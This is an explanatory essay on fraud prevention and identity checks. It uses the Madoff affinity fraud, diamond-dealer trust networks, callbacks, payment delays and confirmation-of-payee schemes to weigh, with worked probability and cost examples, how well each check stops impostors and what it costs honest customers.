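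In 2001 American state regulators reported that, over three years, they had acted in more than 20 states against people who used religious belief to win the trust of over 90,000 investors. Such totals cover only the schemes that regulators found, and the SEC says that victims often fail to report a fraud and try to sort it out within the group. The same preference for privacy helps diamond dealers settle their disputes.

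Bernard Madoff ran the largest known fraud of this kind. He was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and treasurer of the board of Yeshiva University. Many of his investors were Jewish charities or people who knew him through clubs and friends. Madoff paid earlier investors with new investors' money and sent everyone false statements. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion. Investors had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had paid in.

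Madoff used his own name, and his friends were right about who he was. He also had an enormous amount of future business to lose. That didn't keep him honest, because the repeated-dealing condition assumes that other people notice cheating. If they notice only some of the time, a cheat has less to fear, as with the dishonest voucher described earlier. For the dealer with $450,000 at stake, a 10 per cent chance of discovery reduces the expected loss to $45,000. People who trust each other tend to check less, so a community's trust can weaken the threat of lost business that supports it.

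Many of Madoff's investors took comfort from friends who had received steady returns for years. Those friends were honest, but they had seen the same kind of false account statements. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had never properly verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. Madoff told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught in 2006, when he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers. One call to the clearing house would have shown that the shares did not exist.

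Some officials have tried to spread news of misconduct beyond the group. In 2016, Utah, which has had many affinity frauds among members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, opened a public register of people convicted of serious financial crimes, with their photographs. It works much like the wall of the Diamond Dealers Club, and likewise includes only fraudsters who have already been caught.

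### From meetings to phones and messages

The diamond trade was becoming too large to rely on handshakes alone by the time Bernstein studied it. Its world federation had twenty bourses, many of them in Asia, and a member of one could trade at all of them. The federation was considering a computer database of arbitration judgments and a rule requiring every bourse to have a fax machine for sending credit information. Younger dealers, who knew their partners less well, often wrote down the main terms of a deal.

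Technology of this kind can replace gossip fairly well. A dealer in New York can learn within minutes that someone in Antwerp has always paid. But the dealer still has to find out whether that person sent the message asking for a stone on credit. In a trading hall, the dealer can recognize the person asking and already knows their reputation.

Banks face the same change. The consumer group Which? says British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015. UK Finance says that 66 per cent of frauds in which victims authorise the payment themselves now begin online, and another 17 per cent begin by phone or text. Pitts would have found it much harder to help her customer through an app. The woman could have sent the money from her car with the fake sheriff still on the line, and nobody would have seen her shaking.

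An app notices some things a teller would miss, such as a new device or an unusual way of typing. It can also delay a payment and put the customer through to a person. That person should ask open questions, because fraudsters often coach victims on what to tell the bank. Pitts's customer had her story about the boat ready but had no answer when Pitts asked for details.

Messaging creates a further risk for small communities. Suppose fifty dealers share a chat group where they post warnings about bad debts. An impostor who takes over one member's account can see who trusts whom, ask for goods in that member's name, and post a false warning about anyone who becomes suspicious. The group has to remove the account quickly, and members need another way to reach the account's real owner.

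Members of communities that still meet can exchange phone numbers in the trading hall for later callbacks. A private banker and a client can do the same at their next meeting, and agree on what to do if a call seems suspicious. With that arrangement, Kabatznik might have been able to deal with his banker again within an afternoon.

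## Comparing and combining the checks

Clive Kabatznik's banker already had a number to call him back on, but a bank has no such number for an applicant it has never dealt with. The best check therefore depends on the type of fraud. Most of the cases described so far are one of five types: a payment request in a known executive's name, a new account in a false name, a remote hire under a false identity, recovery of an account by someone posing as its owner, and a long deception by someone who first builds a relationship with the victim.

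| Check | What it tests | How an impostor passes | Attacks it can help stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and selfie | Whether the identity exists and belongs to the applicant | Doctors the document, or swaps the face and injects the video | New account, remote hire, account recovery |
| Familiar voice or face | Whether the caller resembles someone the listener knows | Uses a voice clone or a face swap | Few, now that copies are cheap |
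| Private question or code word | Whether the caller knows a shared secret | Finds the answer in a mailbox, or tricks someone into saying it | Payment request, account recovery |
| Callback | Whether the person at a number on file made the request | Takes over the number, or changes the record first | Payment request |
| Cryptographic key | Whether the request comes from a registered device | Steals the device, or persuades staff to register a new one | Payment request |
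| Vouch | Whether someone else will confirm the claim | Deceives, bribes or imitates the voucher | New account, remote hire, account recovery |
| Meeting in person | Whether the person can appear, and looks the same next time | Sends a stand-in | New account, remote hire |
| Past dealings | Whether the request fits the person's habits | Studies the habits, or spends months creating them | Payment request |
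| Payment control | Whether the payment itself makes sense | Persuades staff to override it, or uses an account that fits the story | Payment request, long deception |

When a firm receives a payment request, it can check the caller against something it already had, such as a phone number, a key or a shared memory. It has nothing like this for a new customer or a remote hire, so it has to rely on the state that issued the person's passport or on someone who knows them. Signed digital credentials make the state's confirmation of identity much harder to forge.

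Account recovery falls in between, because the service has dealt with the owner for years but the owner has usually lost the password or phone that would prove who they are.

Helen, the supplier's account manager who vanished with the deposit, would have passed nearly every check in the table. A document check might have exposed her false name, but firms rarely ask someone in her role for a passport. A check on her company or on the payment would have been more likely to catch the fraud.

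No published trial appears to have compared acquaintance or vouching with document checks using the same impostors. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) comes closest, but it compares recovery through trusted friends with websites' usual password recovery, not with passports. Based on a review of earlier research, it judges recovery through friends safer but less dependable, because the friends may be unavailable.

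Error rates from separate studies cannot show which check works better, because the studies used different attacks. The American government tested document software on fakes from its own investigators' laboratory, while the study of recovery through friends used forged emails and phone calls. A low failure rate in one study may only mean that its attackers were less skilled. The two methods would be easiest to compare in account recovery, because a company could randomly assign consenting users to document checks or recovery through friends and have the same testers attack both.

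### What a passed check is worth

A clerk who has run a check still has to decide how far to trust the result. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

*chance that a request is false after it passes = false requests that pass ÷ all requests that pass*

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm receives 1,000 unusual payment requests, 100 of them false, and that a familiar voice convinces the clerk in 98 per cent of genuine cases and 80 per cent of false ones. The clerk then passes 882 genuine requests and 80 false ones. Of the 962 that pass, 8.3 per cent are false, only slightly less than the 10 per cent among all the requests.

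Suppose instead that the clerk calls back, and that 95 per cent of genuine requests and 2 per cent of false ones pass this check. Then 855 genuine requests and 2 false ones get through, so the remaining risk is 0.23 per cent.

The callback rejects more genuine requests than the voice check does, but it is far more useful because passing it is much stronger evidence that a request is genuine. A genuine request is 47.5 times as likely as a false one to pass the callback, but only 1.2 times as likely to pass the voice check.

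A failed check is also informative. In this example, 38 requests fail the voice check and 20 of them are false, so a failed voice check raises the probability that a request is false from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. The callback stops 143 requests. The clerk should hold all of these payments, although 45 of them, nearly a third, are genuine requests from a director who can't be reached, for example because of a flight.

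The same figures show whether a check is worth its cost. If every request is for £40,000, a firm that relies on the voice loses £3.2 million per 1,000 requests, and one that calls back loses £80,000. Suppose each callback takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at £30 an hour, and each delay to a genuine payment costs £500. Calling back then saves £3.12 million and costs £18,500, made up of £5,000 in wages and £13,500 in extra delays. It remains worthwhile unless fewer than about one request in 1,500 is false. The case for calling back is therefore strong for every unusual request, but weaker for routine payments to an account the firm has used for years.

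The 10 per cent starting point is a guess, and the clerk should adjust it to the request. A demand for secrecy, a new account and a deadline might together justify starting at 50 per cent. A successful callback would then reduce the risk to 2.1 per cent, an expected loss of about £825 on a £40,000 payment, so a second check would be worth the trouble.

### When two checks count as one

It is tempting to multiply. If an impostor has a 2 per cent chance of passing each of two checks, the chance of passing both looks like 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500. The correct rule is slightly different:

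*chance of passing both = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second, given success at the first*

Suppose the clerk rings the director's mobile and also texts a code to it. An impostor who has taken over the number receives both, so one who passes the first check has a close to 100 per cent chance of passing the second. The second check therefore adds almost no protection, and the firm's risk stays near one in 50.

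Adding a weak check of the same kind can even leave the clerk slightly worse informed. Suppose a video call also passes 98 per cent of genuine callers and 80 per cent of impostors. If the two checks failed independently, passing both would reduce the 10 per cent risk to 6.9 per cent. But an impostor who can clone a voice can probably swap a face as well. If every impostor who passes the voice check also passes the video call, the risk after both is 8.5 per cent, slightly higher than after the voice check alone, because the video call has turned away some genuine callers and no impostors.

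Impostors often supply the second check themselves, as with the fake lawyers in the $129 million scheme. Account recovery can help them in a similar way. Gong and Wang note that Facebook asked locked-out users to name their trustees, but revealed the rest once a user named one correctly. An attacker who guessed that one close friend was a trustee therefore learned whom else to deceive or hack.

The clerk can test a pair of checks by looking for a single phone, mailbox, meeting link or person that would get an impostor past both. A callback to the director and a call to the supplier on the number printed on an old invoice share none of these. But both depend on the clerk, whom an impostor might fluster or flatter into skipping them, so it helps to have someone else do at least one.

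### Controls on the payment itself

A firm can also apply rules that don't depend on who is asking. Common ones are to require a second approver, impose a waiting period and check the receiving account.

**A second approver** is another employee who has to agree before the money leaves. This adds little if the approver just asks the clerk whether the director called and the clerk says yes. The approver needs to check something new, such as by making the callback or comparing the invoice with the original order. The approver also needs enough standing to refuse. Refusing would have been difficult at Fideuram, where the chairman wanted the payments made. A back office stopped one wire in the $129 million scheme after an employee had authorised it, but no published study appears to measure how often second approvers catch frauds.

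**A waiting period** stops an impostor from rushing the victim. The best results come from Malaysia, where the central bank introduced a 12-hour pause when a customer registers a new device or raises a transfer limit. Customers can also use a "kill switch" to block their accounts. CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* reports that unauthorised transactions involving malware and phishing fell by 52 per cent in 2024. The measures came as a package, so the effect of the pause alone is unknown. They also targeted thieves who break into accounts, whereas in CEO fraud the account's rightful user sends the money.

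Singapore's banks let customers lock part of their savings so that they can release it only in person, at a branch or cash machine. By mid-2025, according to CGAP, 370,000 people had locked more than S$30 billion, an average of about S$81,000 each. Customers like the feature, but these figures don't measure how much fraud it prevents. In October 2024, Britain's Treasury announced that banks would be able to hold suspicious payments for up to four working days (Money Wellness, *Banks given 3 extra days to delay payments in fraud crackdown*, 2024).

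Stopping a payment beforehand is much better than trying to recover it afterwards. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million, or 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion at stake in the 3,900 cases it handled, according to Security Point Break (2026). The frozen money equals only about 3 per cent of all the losses the FBI counted that year. British payment firms recovered 16 per cent of the value of the scam claims that qualified for refunds, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

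A payment delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the payment. Moore's *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* proposes that bank customers choose a threshold, perhaps $10,000, above which the bank delays any payment and tells a trusted contact. The delay could last from 24 hours to 30 days. The customer could not change the settings while a large payment was pending, so a fraudster would gain nothing by persuading the customer to turn the protection off.

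Moore's main example is Barry Heitin, a retired lawyer who lost $740,000 to people posing as investigators. His financial adviser doubted the withdrawals, so the fraudsters had him move his savings to a less careful firm. His bank and his gold dealer also voiced concern, but neither blocked the payments. A named contact with 30 days to ask questions might well have saved him. Nobody has tested the proposal, though, and Moore expects some criminals to split payments into smaller ones or wait, as Helen did for eight months.

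A check on the receiving account would suit the clerk's Friday call especially well, because the clerk wouldn't have to decide whether the director's voice is real. The clerk can call the supplier on a number from last year's invoices and ask whether it has changed banks. The clerk's bank can also check the name on the new account through confirmation of payee.

Evidence on that name check is mixed. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compared British banks that had introduced the check with firms that had not, on only the types of scam it might stop, such as CEO fraud. By the end of 2021, the value of these scams had fallen by 17 per cent at the banks with the check, relative to the other firms. By the second quarter of 2022, the regulator found "no discernible impact".

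Some of the apparent early benefit was probably fraud moving to firms without the check. Those firms handled less than 5 per cent of payments but received 15 to 20 per cent of the relevant scams by value. When a criminal switches to an account at one of them, the gap between the two groups widens, but victims lose just as much. This is a good reason to make the check universal, as the European Union did in October 2025. CGAP cites a 70 per cent drop in invoice fraud within nine months at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, but the figure comes from Surepay, which sells the check.

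An impostor can also prepare the victim for the warning by saying that the account belongs to a holding company. Such excuses work partly because many warnings concern legitimate payments. The Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (2025) found that about 5 per cent of public bodies' checks gave a result that should prompt a fraud inquiry. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, at least 49 of every 50 such results would be false alarms.

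Australian figures give a similar impression. COBA, which represents customer-owned banks, says that customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a mismatch, and that over 10,000 of these (about 2 per cent) were going to accounts on a shared financial-crime list. The rest presumably included payments with typing mistakes, payments to honest businesses with a different trading name, and payments to criminal accounts not yet listed. Still, stopping 10,000 such payments is a useful result for a check that takes seconds.

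Making banks refund fraud victims may achieve more than any one of these controls. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into making a payment, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. Firms responded with measures such as closer monitoring, payment delays and specialist staff. Frontier Economics found that monthly scam losses were afterwards about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year, against £44 million to £56 million in added costs. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, the evaluation had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and some charities, up to £85,000, so a building firm large enough to have a finance department may have to bear its own loss.

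### What the checks cost honest people

Document checks exclude people who have no documents. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* puts the latest estimate at 800 million, down from 850 million in 2021. Many are children whose births nobody registered. In the World Bank's 2021 *ID4D Global Dataset*, adults without ID in low-income countries most often cited the documents required to apply as the reason (46 per cent), followed by distance and cost. Around a third of people without ID worldwide had trouble using financial services or applying for a job.

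Vouching helps some of these people, but it excludes newcomers who know nobody. The effect depends on how a bank combines the two. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of honest applicants lack documents and 10 per cent lack a suitable voucher. Impostors pass the document check 2 per cent of the time and obtain a false vouch 5 per cent of the time. If all of these are independent, the results are:

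- A bank that requires both turns away 14.5 per cent of honest applicants and admits 0.1 per cent of impostors.
- A bank that accepts either turns away 0.5 per cent of honest applicants but admits 6.9 per cent of impostors, because they can try both.

Accepting either documents or vouching would help fewer people than it might seem, because applicants who lack one often lack the other. A refugee, for example, may arrive with neither papers nor friends who can vouch for them. A sensible compromise is to accept either for an account with a low limit and ask for more evidence before raising the limit.

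Disabled people can fail identity checks even when they have documents and friends. In Oommen and Sharma's tally, all 13 blind and partially sighted Americans interviewed reported trouble logging in to government services (elsewhere the paper counts 16). One lost her place on the website whenever she left the page to get an emailed code. Another needed a friend's help to use a terminal in a government office because it had no raised buttons or braille. She had to say her Social Security number aloud, which put her at risk of identity theft by anyone who overheard.

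Many of these barriers come from how a check is designed rather than from its type. One man could use Apple's Face ID, which guides the user with sound and vibration, but needed sighted help with a government contractor's face scan. Another interviewee easily verified his identity on a video call with a trained agent, though few organisations offered this.

Ending phone verification in response to voice cloning could make services harder to reach. Several interviewees relied on the telephone because it was the easiest option for them. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration stopped verifying people by phone for many services and told them to go online or visit an office, even as it was closing offices. It later exempted some benefit applications. In 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. Calling people back at a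 number on file would let more of them keep using the phone without relying on their voices to identify them.

Checks based on acquaintance also invite favouritism. A manager who can waive a rule for people he knows may waive it mostly for people who share his background, and an honest newcomer will find it hard to prove. No study of identity vouching appears to have measured the problem. Firms can reduce it by accepting acquaintance as an additional way to pass a check while still requiring the callback for everyone.

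Both approaches reduce privacy. A document check can leave copies of a customer's passport and facial image with another company, while a trusted contact learns about the customer's finances. When Moore presented his proposal at a workshop, one participant warned that an abusive partner could insist on being the contact and then block the money the victim needed to leave. Moore suggests that a trust company could serve as the contact instead, which would also help customers who have nobody suitable to name.

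Delays can cost honest customers money. In a New Zealand case, a bank refused to send a customer's $500,000 payment for gold while it checked for fraud, and he complained that the price had risen by the time he could buy it. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that the ombudsman's office sided with the bank over the delay, though the customer accepted $1,500 from the bank for explaining the delay badly.

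Some controls take staff time but also save it. The Scottish Government estimates that name checks saved public bodies about 60 hours in 2025 by catching nonexistent accounts before staff had to deal with returned payments. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator expected that extending name checks to about 400 more firms would cost the industry around £20 million a year and prevent £6.5 million to £19 million in fraud. It went ahead because it thought the checks would prevent more fraud than estimated and would also stop payments sent to the wrong account by mistake.
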